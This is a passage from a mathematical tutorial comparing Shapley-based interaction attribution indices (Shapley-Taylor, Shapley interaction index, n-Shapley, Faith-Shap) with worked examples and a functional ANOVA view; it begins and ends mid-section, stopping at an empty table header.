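$$\delta_{\{i\}}v(\emptyset)=(-1)^{1-0}\,v(\emptyset)+(-1)^{1-1}\,v(\{i\})=v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset).$$

This difference involves no averaging over orderings, so it is the main effect $I_{\{i\}}$ for every $k\ge 2$. When $k=1$, a single feature is itself a group of size $k$, so its attribution is averaged over orderings and equals the Shapley value.

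Computing all $n$ main effects takes only $n+1$ values of $v$, one for the empty set and one for each single feature. With 20 features that is 21 values, whereas the exact formula for a Shapley value or a pair attribution uses all $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$.

Main effects are also easy to plot, because $v(\{i\})$ depends on the input only through $x_i$ under all three conventions for absent features. Two loan applicants of the same age have the same main effect for age whatever their other features, but their Shapley values for age may differ. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) plots both quantities against age for a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts income. The Shapley values are scattered, while the single-feature Möbius coefficients form a curve. With the interventional expectation, this curve is the partial dependence plot,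 which shows the model's average output as one input varies, minus the overall average prediction.

### Main effect plus half the pairs

In the previous section's worked game, the main effects of 2, 1 and 0 leave 10 of the 13 to the pairs. Splitting each pair's attribution equally between its two features gives back the Shapley values:

$$\phi_i=v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)+\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}I_{\{i,j\}}.$$

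To prove this, start from the formula that splits every Möbius coefficient $m(T)$ equally among the members of $T$. The term for $T=\{i\}$ is the main effect. Now take a larger group $T$ with $t$ members, one of which is $i$. At order 2, each pair inside $T$ gets a fraction $1/\binom t2=2/(t(t-1))$ of $m(T)$, and $t-1$ of those pairs contain $i$. Together they get

$$(t-1)\cdot\frac{2}{t(t-1)}=\frac2t.$$

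Half of that is $1/t$, which is feature $i$'s share of $m(T)$ in the Shapley value.

The pair attributions in the worked game were 6 for {1,2} and 2 for each of the others, so

$$\phi_1=2+\tfrac12(6+2)=6,\qquad \phi_2=1+\tfrac12(6+2)=5,\qquad \phi_3=0+\tfrac12(2+2)=2.$$

The same argument works at any order if each group's attribution is split equally among its members. At order 3, for example, feature 1 gets $2+4/2+6/3=6$.

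*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) proves the starting formula, the equal split of Möbius coefficients, by counting how often each interaction appears in the Shapley value's sum over subsets. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign. The value can also be zero because the feature's pairs cancel its main effect, for example when the main effect is 1 and the pairs sum to −2.

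One can also rearrange the formula to define the main effect of $i$ as its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pairwise interaction values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) does this but uses pair values from the Shapley interaction index, so the result generally differs from $v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$.

### The matrix layout

Laberge and Pequignot arrange an order-2 explanation as a matrix with the main effects on the diagonal. For two different features $i$ and $j$, the entry is

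$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\;\delta_{ij}v(S).$$

The closed form of the Shapley-Taylor index has twice this weight at $k=2$, so each off-diagonal entry is half the pair's attribution. Every pair occupies two cells, $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$, and the whole matrix therefore sums to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. For the worked game:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
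| **1** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| **2** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The row sums are the Shapley values, since each row contains one main effect and half of each of that feature's pairs.

The convention is harmless as long as the reader knows about it. Someone who reads the 3 in the first row as the attribution to {1,2} will understate the interaction by half. Someone who adds only the diagonal and the cells above it will get 8 instead of 13.

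### AND and OR

The first section included a model that needs both features to be positive (AND) and one that needs only one (OR). Both features have a Shapley value of 1/2 in each model, but the order-2 explanations differ. In AND, neither feature changes the output alone, so both main effects are 0 and the pair attribution is 1. In OR, either feature alone raises the output by 1, so both main effects are 1. These add up to 2, but the two features together raise the output by only 1, so the pair attribution is −1. Adding half the pair attribution to each main effect gives the Shapley value, as $0+\tfrac12$ in AND and $1-\tfrac12$ in OR.

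OR has a negative Möbius coefficient because the Möbius decomposition writes every model as a sum of products, and OR written this way is $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) uses a decomposition with two kinds of term, one that is active when all of a group's features are present and another that is active when any of them is. OR then needs only a single term of the second kind, with value 1. However, this decomposition is not unique, because it has about twice as many terms as there are values of $v$, and $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ is still a valid way to write OR.

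### When no feature does anything alone

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a main effect of zero. In a majority vote, the output is 1 if at least half of the $n$ features are present and 0 otherwise. With five features, no single feature can produce a majority, so all the main effects are zero and each of the ten pairs gets 1/10. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable and conclude that majority functions are "all about interaction".

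Tsai and colleagues see the same kind of zero as a defect. They describe 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but any two people have a probability $p$ of failing to cooperate, which gives

$$v(S)=|S|-p\binom{|S|}{2}\quad\text{if } |S|\ge2,\qquad v(S)=0\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

Nobody can do the task alone, so all the main effects are zero. Tsai and colleagues argue that an individual effect of about 1 would be more reasonable, because an attribution should also reflect what a person adds to larger teams. They would expect a pair effect close to $-p$.

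With $p=0.1$, the full team produces 5.5, and each of the 55 pairs gets 0.1. These values are positive even though extra pairs cause friction, because the pairs also get credit for making the task possible. With $p=0.2$, friction cancels the full team's output, so $v(N)=0$. The main effects are zero, so the pair values must also sum to zero, and by symmetry each is zero. All 66 attributions are then zero, as they would be in a game where no team produced anything, even though a team of five produces 3 here.

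The objection seems right to me for this game. Efficiency and symmetry do not require the zeros. Main effects of 1 and pair effects of −0.2 also sum to zero, and they reproduce the output of every team except a team of one, which is the only team size the Shapley-Taylor main effect uses.

Sometimes, though, the analyst wants to know about a feature or phrase in isolation. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) scores a group of features by setting them to their actual values, leaving everything else at the baseline, and subtracting the baseline output. For a single feature, this score is the main effect in the baseline game. One of the paper's examples is the phrase "not very bad", where the analyst wants a score for "very bad" by itself. Leaving "not" in place would mix the negation into that score.

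### Swapping the input and the baseline

Main effects also depend on the direction of the comparison. Laberge and Pequignot describe baseline attributions as answers to contrastive questions, such as why a model gives person A a higher stroke risk than person B. Suppose the model is the AND of two features, smoking and high blood pressure. Person A has both and person B has neither.

Explaining A's score with B as the baseline means starting with B's values and switching them to A's. Changing only one value leaves the output at 0, so the main effects are zero and the pair gets 1. Explaining B's score with A as the baseline means starting with A's values. Changing either one alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature has a main effect of −1.

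| Model | A against B: main effects | Pair | B against A: main effects | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0 | 1 | −1, −1 | 1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0 | −1 |

In OR the main effects disappear instead. The Shapley values only change sign, from 1/2 to −1/2, in both models.

In general, swapping input and baseline turns $v(S)$ into $v(N\setminus S)$, because the features that used to have the input's values now have the baseline's. The new main effect of feature $i$ is

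$$v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(N).$$

This compares the full set with the set that lacks only $i$, whereas the original main effect used neither value. The Shapley value averages over sets of every size with weights that are symmetric in set size, so reversing the comparison only changes its sign.

In the worked game, the main effects change from 2, 1 and 0 to −12, −11 and −6. Feature 3 now has a main effect because removing it from the full set eliminates the three-way interaction of 6. The pairwise effects change from 6, 2 and 2 to 8, 4 and 4, so all six values sum to −13.

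A statement like "feature 3 has no main effect" is incomplete without the starting point. An interventional or observational expectation has no single baseline to swap with the input, but the main effect still measures the change from a state in which no feature values are known.

### Pure, partial and full effects

With its sign reversed, the main effect of the swapped game is feature $i$'s last-in contribution to the original game, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, which is how much the feature adds when all the others are present. Many explanation methods report this quantity. Covert and colleagues list occlusion, permutation tests and feature ablation among the methods that remove one feature at a time. The only method they list that adds one feature to the empty set is univariate predictors, which are models trained on one feature each.

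Fumagalli and colleagues place the Shapley value between the main effect and the last-in contribution. They call the main effect the pure effect, the Shapley value the partial effect, and the last-in contribution the full effect. All three include $m(\{i\})$ in full, but they differ in how much they include of the coefficients of larger groups that contain $i$.

| Effect of feature $i$ | Definition | Share of $m(T)$ for a larger $T$ containing $i$ | Worked game | AND | OR |
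|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | $v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$ | 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Partial | Shapley value | $1/\lvert T\rvert$ | 6, 5, 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Full | $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$ | 1 | 12, 11, 6 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Only the partial effects are guaranteed to add up to the prediction gap. The full effects in the worked game sum to 29, because they count the triple's 6 three times and the pair's 4 twice.

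*The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) connects the main effect and the last-in contribution to causal mediation analysis, which studies how a treatment affects an outcome through intermediate variables. If the features are the intermediate variables, the main effect is the pure indirect effect and the last-in contribution is the total indirect effect.

Interactions have more influence further down the table, but the values do not necessarily increase. For OR, they fall from 1 to 0. They can also change sign, as Fumagalli and colleagues found with a language model that scores the sentiment of film reviews. In "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" has a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. The word slightly lowers the score on its own, but its strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" raise the score.

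The same team also examined a model of Californian house prices, this time with a game in which the value of a set of features is the variance in the model's output that the set explains. Median income had almost no pure effect but a large full effect, and latitude and longitude were prominent in its interactions. Ranking the features by main effects alone would have put median income near the bottom.

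Full effects have the opposite weakness, because they miss features that duplicate each other. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome, with some random noise added at each step. Let $v(S)$ be the variance of the outcome that the variables in $S$ explain. The three effects are then:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Sum |
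|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Partial | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 | 3 |
| Full | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Once $X_3$ is known, the other two variables add nothing, so their full effects are zero. Their pure effects are positive because each carries some information about $X_3$. The variables jointly explain a variance of 3, but the pure effects sum to more than this and the full effects sum to less. *TempShap* (2026) reports a milder case with two equally noisy copies of one signal, where removing features one at a time credits the two copies with only about half their joint value.

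*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first-in and last-in versions "marginal importance" and "conditional importance" when $v$ measures predictive performance. Here "marginal" and "conditional" refer to which other features are present when $i$ is added, not to marginal and conditional expectations, which are ways of filling in absent features.

An order-2 Shapley-Taylor explanation gives each feature's pure effect directly, and adding half of the feature's pair attributions gives its partial effect. The explanation does not determine the full effects. Adding feature 1's whole pair attributions to its main effect gives $2+6+2=10$, but its full effect is 12. The sum is 2 too low because the two pairs that contain feature 1 were assigned only two thirds of the triple's 6. The sum would be correct if the model had no interactions among three or more features.

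Computing the full effects separately requires only $v(N)$ and the $n$ values with one feature missing. For 20 features, 42 values of $v$ give both the pure and the full effects. A feature whose pure and full effects differ must take part in an interaction, but if they agree, its interactions may be absent or may cancel.

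## Other ways to share higher-order interactions

An order-2 explanation has no entry for a group of three or more features, so the Möbius coefficient of such a group must be assigned to its pairs, its single features or both. Shapley-Taylor assigns all of it to the pairs. Other indices also assign a share to the single features, and in the two best-known ones that share can be negative. In 2023, Fumagalli and colleagues still described the right extension of the Shapley value to interactions as an open question.

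Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, compare such methods by their rules for distributing "synergies", which are Möbius coefficients treated as functions of the input. The same approach makes it easy to see how much freedom an index has at order 2. Suppose it is linear, symmetric and efficient and treats dummy features correctly. Then we can follow the coefficient of each group $T$ separately. Nothing goes outside $T$, every feature in $T$ gets the same fraction $a_t$, and every pair gets the same fraction $b_t$, where $t$ is the size of $T$. Efficiency requires

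$$t\,a_t+\binom t2 b_t=1,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad a_t+\frac{t-1}{2}\,b_t=\frac1t.$$

That leaves one number to choose for each group size. The second equation also shows that a feature's main effect plus half its pair attributions equals its Shapley value under every index of this kind, including Shapley-Taylor. The indices differ only in how they divide that value between the feature's main effect and its pairs.

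Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose a "baseline test for interactions", which requires a group of up to $k$ features to keep its whole coefficient. At order 2 this means $a_2=0$. Shapley-Taylor's interaction distribution axiom is stronger and also sets $a_t=0$ for all larger groups. The main efficient rivals pass the weaker test, so they give the same explanation when a model has no interactions among more than $k$ features.

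Many models have higher-order interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg measure the average size of the interacting groups, weighting each group by the absolute value of its Möbius coefficient. In the worked game, with coefficients of 2, 1, 4 and 6, this average is $(1\cdot3+2\cdot4+3\cdot6)/13\approx2.2$. Among the classifiers they trained, nearest-neighbour models were often less accurate than a model with no interactions, but they had very high averages, so the choice of index matters a lot for them.

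### The Shapley interaction index

For two features $i$ and $j$, the index of Grabisch and Roubens measures how much the presence of $j$ changes the Shapley value of $i$. In the worked game, if feature 2 is always present, feature 1 adds 6 when it arrives before feature 3 and 12 when it arrives after, so its Shapley value is 9. If feature 2 is removed, feature 1 adds 2 either way, so its Shapley value is 2. The interaction between features 1 and 2 is therefore $9-2=7$.

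The recursive axiom extends this to larger groups. The interaction of a group $S$ is the interaction of $S\setminus\{j\}$ when $j$ is always present, minus the same interaction when $j$ is absent. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An interaction index for multichoice games*, restate the theorem that Grabisch and Roubens proved in 1999: together with linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and the requirement that the single features' values add up to the whole gain, the recursive axiom leaves exactly one index. Its formula, with $J_S$ for the value of a group, is

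$$J_S=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\delta_S v(T)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

An equivalent version of the axiom treats a pair as a single merged player. In the worked game, the merged player {1,2} adds 7 before feature 3 and 13 after it, so its Shapley value is 10. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 2 in the game without feature 2, and feature 2 has a Shapley value of 1 in the game without feature 1. The merged player's value exceeds the sum of these two by $10-2-1=7$ again.

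Each value therefore has its own meaning and does not change with the order of explanation the analyst picks. The drawback is that the values do not add up to the prediction. For single features, $J_S$ is the Shapley value, so in the worked game 6, 5 and 2 already sum to the full 13. The pairs add another 7, 3 and 3, for a total of 26. Tsai and colleagues point out that the index could be efficient only if all the interactions summed to zero.

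### Restoring the total with n-Shapley values

The repair mentioned in the previous section subtracts half of each pair's value from the Shapley values of its two features. In the worked game this gives

$$6-\tfrac12(7+3)=1,\qquad 5-\tfrac12(7+3)=0,\qquad 2-\tfrac12(3+3)=-1.$$

The main effects and pairs now sum to 13. Bordt and von Luxburg extend the repair to any order of explanation and call the results n-Shapley values, where the "n" is the order, written $k$ here:

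$$J_S^{(k)}=\sum_{\substack{K\subseteq N\setminus S\\ |K|\le k-|S|}}B_{|K|}\,J_{S\cup K}.$$

The constants are the Bernoulli numbers, $B_0=1$, $B_1=-\tfrac12$, $B_2=\tfrac16$, $B_3=0$ and so on. They come from efficiency. Raising the order from $k-1$ to $k$ introduces a new value $J_T$ for every group $T$ of size $k$, and the attributions to the smaller groups inside $T$ have to fall by the same total. If each subset of size $s$ changes by $B_{k-s}J_T$, the condition is

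$$1+\sum_{s=1}^{k-1}\binom ks B_{k-s}=0.$$

For $k=2$ this is $1+2B_1=0$, and for $k=3$ it is $1+3B_1+3B_2=0$. In the worked game, the step to order 3 subtracts 3 (half of the triple's 6) from each pair and adds 1 (a sixth of the 6) to each feature. The result is the list of Möbius coefficients, which Shapley-Taylor also gives at order 3.

The order-2 main effects are hard to interpret. Feature 3 gets −1, although adding it to a set of known features raises the value by 6 when features 1 and 2 are both present and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The −1 arises only because the pairs {1,3} and {2,3} receive 3 each, and half of their total of 6 is subtracted from feature 3's Shapley value of 2.

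Higher-order interactions also make these main effects depend on the other features' values. In Bordt and von Luxburg's plots of the attributions to age, the scatter seen in the Shapley values shrank at orders 2 and 4 but disappeared only at order 10, the number of features. Shapley-Taylor main effects have no such scatter even at order 2.

### Faith-Shap as the best-fitting polynomial

Tsai and colleagues begin with a different property of the Shapley value. If we approximate $v(S)$ by a constant plus one number for each feature in $S$, and choose the numbers by a suitably weighted least-squares regression, we get the Shapley values. Faith-Shap keeps the regression and adds a term for every group of up to $k$ features. It minimises

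$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le k}E_T\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

and requires an exact fit for the empty set and the full set, where the weight is infinite.

The axioms determine the weights. Every index that comes from such a regression is linear. It is symmetric only if the weights depend on nothing but the size of the set, and it is efficient only if the two extreme sets have infinite weight. Adding the dummy axiom leaves the weights above as the only possibility. The solution has a closed form. Write $s$ for the size of $S$ and $t$ for the size of $T$, and let the sum run over every group $T$ that contains $S$ and has more than $k$ features. Then

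$$E_S=m(S)+(-1)^{k-s}\,\frac{s}{k+s}\binom ks\sum_{T}m(T)\,\binom{t-1}{k}\bigg/\binom{t+k-1}{k+s}.$$

Kim and Lee interpret this as the Möbius coefficient plus a correction that depends only on groups larger than the explanation's order. At order 2, a triple adds −1/6 of its coefficient to each of its features and 1/2 to each of its pairs. In the worked game, this gives main effects of 1, 0 and −1 and pair interactions of 7, 3 and 3, the same as the n-Shapley values.

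We can see what the regression achieves by rebuilding each set's value as the sum of the attributions to the groups inside it. With three features, all six sets between the empty and the full set have equal weight.

| Set | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True $v(S)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Rebuilt from Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Rebuilt from Faith-Shap | 1 | 0 | −1 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

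Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features and 2 too high for every pair, so its squared errors sum to 12. Faith-Shap is off by 1 for every single feature and every pair, so its squared errors sum to 6. The −1 for feature 3 makes no sense as an effect, but it is a valid regression coefficient. It offsets the positive pair terms and has to be read together with them.

Shapley-Taylor, the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap each attribute to a pair a weighted average of its derivative in the multilinear extension, as the probability $t$ that each feature is present goes from 0 to 1. The weighting density is $2(1-t)$ for Shapley-Taylor, 1 for the Shapley interaction index, and $6t(1-t)$ for Faith-Shap, which is largest at $t = 1/2$. For a pair inside a triple, the derivative is proportional to $t$, which averages 1/3 under the Shapley-Taylor density and 1/2 under the other two. Faith-Shap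 and the n-Shapley values therefore coincide in three-feature games.

### A four-way product

With four features, they differ. For a model that outputs 1 if all four features are present and 0 otherwise, the pair derivative is $t^2$, and its averages under the three densities are 1/6, 1/3 and 0.3. Efficiency then determines the main effects.

| Index at order 2 | Each feature | Each pair | Rebuilt value, one feature | Two features | Three features |
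|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| n-Shapley | −1/4 | 1/3 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Recursive Shapley | 1/16 | 1/8 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The true value of every set in the last three columns is 0, and every index gives the correct value of 1 for all four features. Under Faith-Shap's weights, the squared error of Shapley-Taylor is about twice the minimum, while that of the n-Shapley values is only 6% above the minimum.

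Recursive Shapley, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe in detail, gives the single features a share without any negative numbers. It computes each feature's Shapley value as a function of the input and then applies the Shapley value again to that function. A group of $t$ features passes on $1/t^2$ of its coefficient to each feature and $2/t^2$ to each pair. The plain version also splits a pair's own coefficient, giving half of it to the two main effects, so it fails the baseline test. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore add a version in which groups of up to $k$ features keep their whole coefficient. Both versions give the values in the table. The shares are all positive, but the fit is the worst of the four, with a squared error 2.7 times the minimum.

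The differences grow with the number of features in the product. For $t$ features, the n-Shapley pairs sum to $t/2$ and the main effects to $1-t/2$. With 20 features, these totals are 10 and −9, for an output of 1. The Faith-Shap totals are about 2.7 and −1.7, and they approach 3 and −2 as $t$ increases. Under Shapley-Taylor, the pairs always sum to 1 and the main effects to 0.

### The three-way cross and the majority vote

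Dhamdhere and colleagues use two small models to argue for Shapley-Taylor over the Shapley interaction index. One is a linear model with a three-way cross:

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3.$$

Shapley-Taylor gives the expected main effects of 1 and the expected equal split of $c$ among the three pairs. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, so the pairs sum to $3c/2$, which is 50% more than the actual interaction $c$.

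They then apply the efficiency repair and report a main effect of $1-c/3$ for each feature. This is wrong because the attributions would sum to $3+c/2$, while the prediction is $3+c$. Each feature has a Shapley value of $1+c/3$, and subtracting half the total interaction of its two pairs, $c/2$, gives the correct main effect of $1-c/6$. This turns negative when $c$ exceeds 6, not 3 as they state. The objection still holds after the correction. With $c=12$, every feature raises the output by at least 1 whenever it is added, yet each has a main effect of −1. Faith-Shap gives the same −1 because the model has only three features.

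The majority vote is a less clear-cut case. Shapley-Taylor assigns everything to the pairs, as the previous section described, while the Shapley interaction index assigns zero to every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the zero unexpected, but it results from averaging two opposite effects. With three voters, if the third voter is absent, a majority needs both votes in the pair, so the votes are complements and the pair's discrete derivative is $+1$. If the third voter is present, either vote is enough, so they are substitutes and the derivative is −1. The index weights the two situations equally, which gives zero.

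Faith-Shap also gives zero to every pair when the number of voters is odd, because its weights are symmetric too. Its main effects are then $1/n$, as are those of the n-Shapley values. With three voters, Faith-Shap approximates the outcome as 1/3 for one vote and 2/3 for two, whereas Shapley-Taylor gives 0 and 1/3. The true outcomes are 0 and 1. Whether a majority vote is described as pure interaction or as a rough count of votes depends on whether one cares about the first vote or about all possible numbers of votes.

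The Shapley interaction index assigns −2 to the group of all three voters, which Dhamdhere and colleagues also object to. This value is the group's Möbius coefficient, and Shapley-Taylor gives the same value at order 3. Their stronger objection is that the sum of a majority function's Shapley interaction values over all groups alternates in sign and grows in magnitude without limit as the number of voters increases, although the outcome being explained is always 1.

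### How much the fit matters

Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor leaves the lower orders "impoverished", so everything else is assigned to the pairs. Their main example is the team of 11 people from the previous section, for which they expect main effects near 1 and pair effects near $-p$, the friction in each pair.

The pair attribution is $-p+0.2$ under Shapley-Taylor, $-p+0.1$ under the Shapley interaction index and $-p+0.009$ under Faith-Shap. The added amounts all come from one irregularity, which is that a lone worker produces nothing. The full explanations for $p=0.2$ are as follows.

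| Index at order 2 | Each person | Each pair | Rebuilt output, one person | Rebuilt output, five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n-Shapley | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.191 | 0.95 | 2.86 |
| True output | | | 0 | 3 |

Tsai and colleagues list the Shapley interaction index without the correction that restores efficiency, so their table shows 0 for each person where the n-Shapley value is 0.5. Under Faith-Shap's weights, Shapley-Taylor has 22 times the minimum squared error, and the n-Shapley values have almost 6 times the minimum. Faith-Shap reaches the minimum with a large error for the lone worker and accurate values for nearly every other team.

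Their other example is irregular in the same place. A family of 11 earns 3 for each wind turbine its members manage. Building turbines for $s$ members costs $s+2\ln(s+1)$, except that a single member pays nothing because the family already owns one turbine. (The printed value function has a sign error in the logarithm, but the published attributions fit this cost.) Tsai and colleagues expect positive interactions because the cost per turbine falls. Faith-Shap gives each member 1.20 and each pair 0.07, while Shapley-Taylor gives each member 3 and each pair −0.29.

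The negative sign has some basis, though, because one member alone earns 3, while two members together lose the free turbine and earn only about 1.8. Both examples are unfavorable to Shapley-Taylor because they put an exception at size one, the only size its main effects measure. They show that it can fit badly, but not how often that happens on trained models.

In experiments on trained models, Tsai and colleagues counted the model evaluations needed to bring the average squared error of the pair values below 0.001. On 15-word film reviews scored by a language model, Faith-Shap needed 887 evaluations, Shapley-Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. On a bank's marketing data with 17 features, the counts were 894, 7,368 and 10,422. These figures partly reflect the estimators, since Faith-Shap used regression and the other two used random orderings. They also exclude the main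 effects, which are trivial to compute for Shapley-Taylor.

The best fit also depends on how the sets are weighted. If every set has the same weight, and the fit need not be exact anywhere, the regression produces a different index, which Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. For the four-way product, it assigns −1/4 to each feature and 1/4 to each pair, plus a constant of 3/16. These terms sum to 11/16, but the prediction is 1. Requiring the correct total, as Faith-Shap does to satisfy efficiency, therefore worsens the average fit over all sets.

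Kim and Lee call Faith-Shap the principled choice "when explanation fidelity matters", and in that case they are right. But a best fit cannot always keep the lower orders pure. In the worked game, the main effect of feature 3 must be 0 for purity and −1 for the best fit. The −1 will mislead someone who wants to know what the feature does alone, but using 0 makes predictions of the model's output for other sets of features less accurate.

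### Which index for which use

Shapley-Taylor suits questions about a single feature, such as how far knowing an applicant's age moves the prediction from the average, or what the curve of that effect looks like across applicants. It also keeps main effects stable when the analyst raises the order from 2 to 3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recommend methods of its type for finding strong interactions of size $k$, and methods like Recursive Shapley for giving weight to interactions of every size up to $k$. At order 2, however, a large Shapley-Taylor attribution to a pair may come from a triple, and the analyst can determine whether it does by computing order 3.

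The Shapley interaction index directly measures the interaction within a particular pair, such as how much knowing a patient's age changes the importance of blood pressure, without any choice of $k$. It is still in active use. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents a new estimator for this and related indices, tested on 54 datasets. The index works for ranking pairs, but not for dividing up a prediction. The n-Shapley values provide main effects and pair interactions that add up, but readers need a warning that a negative main effect may be only a correction.

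Faith-Shap is the best choice when the explanation will serve as a small substitute for the model. For example, an analyst might want to estimate what the model would output if several words were deleted from a review, without running it on every combination of words. For this purpose, the individual coefficients matter less than their sums.

None of these indices reflects how strongly each feature contributes to a joint effect, because $v$ depends only on which features are present. For $f(x)=x_1^{100}x_2$, with input $(2,2)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the Shapley value splits the output equally between the two features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this unsatisfactory and prefer Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the input and assigns 100/101 of the output to $x_1$. Their Sum of Powers method applies the same idea to groups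 of features. For $x_1^4x_2x_3$ at order 2, it gives 5/12 to each pair that contains feature 1 and 1/6 to the remaining pair, while Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair. Sum of Powers requires a smooth model and a fixed baseline.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely, since different combinations of reasonable axioms lead to different indices. If the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap explanations of a prediction differ at order 2, the game must contain interactions among three or more features, so no order-2 explanation can describe it completely.

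## One model under both expectations

The comparison of indices took $v$ as given. This section keeps the index fixed at order-2 Shapley-Taylor and changes only the way absent features get their values. With the interventional expectation, the main effect of feature $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_i,X_{\text{rest}})]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

which is the height of the partial dependence curve at $x_i$, measured from the mean prediction. With the observational expectation, it is

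$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i=x_i]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The observational main effect of feature $i$ includes any information its value gives about the other features, such as what can be inferred about an applicant's income and debt from their age. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that the plot of $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i=x_i]$ is called the "marginal plot" or M plot. The name is unfortunate, since "marginal" elsewhere means the interventional expectation.

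Sarpong and Commey write that observational Shapley values measure how the expected prediction changes once we observe $x_i$. That exactly describes the observational main effect, but the Shapley value also averages over cases in which we already know some of the other features.

### First terms of a functional decomposition

Under either expectation, the Möbius coefficient of a group $S$ depends on the input only through the values $x_S$. We can therefore write it as a function $f_S(x_S)$, and since the coefficients add up to the prediction,

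$$f(x)=f_\emptyset+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

This holds at every input, so a rule for filling in absent features splits the model itself into a constant, one curve per feature, one surface per pair and so on. The constant is the mean prediction and the curves are the main effects. Bordt and von Luxburg also prove the converse, that every such split comes from a game in which $v(S)$ is the sum of the components for all subsets of $S$. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) recommends estimating the whole decomposition, because partial dependence curves leave out interactions and Shapley values mix them with the main effects.

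Statisticians have studied these splits since the 1940s as functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). If the features are independent, the two expectations give the same components. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) restates the classical theorem that these components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. For example, with independent standard normal features, $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ has the components $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, each with variance 1, and the output has variance 3.

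When features are dependent, the classical construction has several versions. Fumagalli and colleagues call the interventional version marginal functional ANOVA and the observational version conditional functional ANOVA. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* that only the marginal version is minimal, meaning it contains only terms the model needs. A model with two correlated features shows where the conditional version's extra terms come from.

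### Two correlated features

Take the model

$$f(x)=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\beta_{12}x_1x_2,$$

where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The derivation needs two facts about this distribution. The average of the product $X_1X_2$ is $\rho$, and the average of $X_2$ among people with $X_1=x_1$ is $\rho x_1$. With $\rho=0.5$, someone who is one standard deviation above the mean on feature 1 is on average half a standard deviation above it on feature 2.

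There are four values of $v$ to work out.

| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | $\beta_{12}\rho$ | $\beta_{12}\rho$ |
| $v(\{1\})$ | $\beta_1x_1$ | $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2\rho x_1+\beta_{12}\rho x_1^2$ |
| $v(\{2\})$ | $\beta_2x_2$ | $\beta_2x_2+\beta_1\rho x_2+\beta_{12}\rho x_2^2$ |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | $f(x)$ | $f(x)$ |

The interventional $v(\{1\})$ is short because $X_2$ keeps its overall mean of 0, which eliminates both terms that contain it. The observational version puts $\rho x_1$ in place of $X_2$. Subtracting gives the attributions:

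| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
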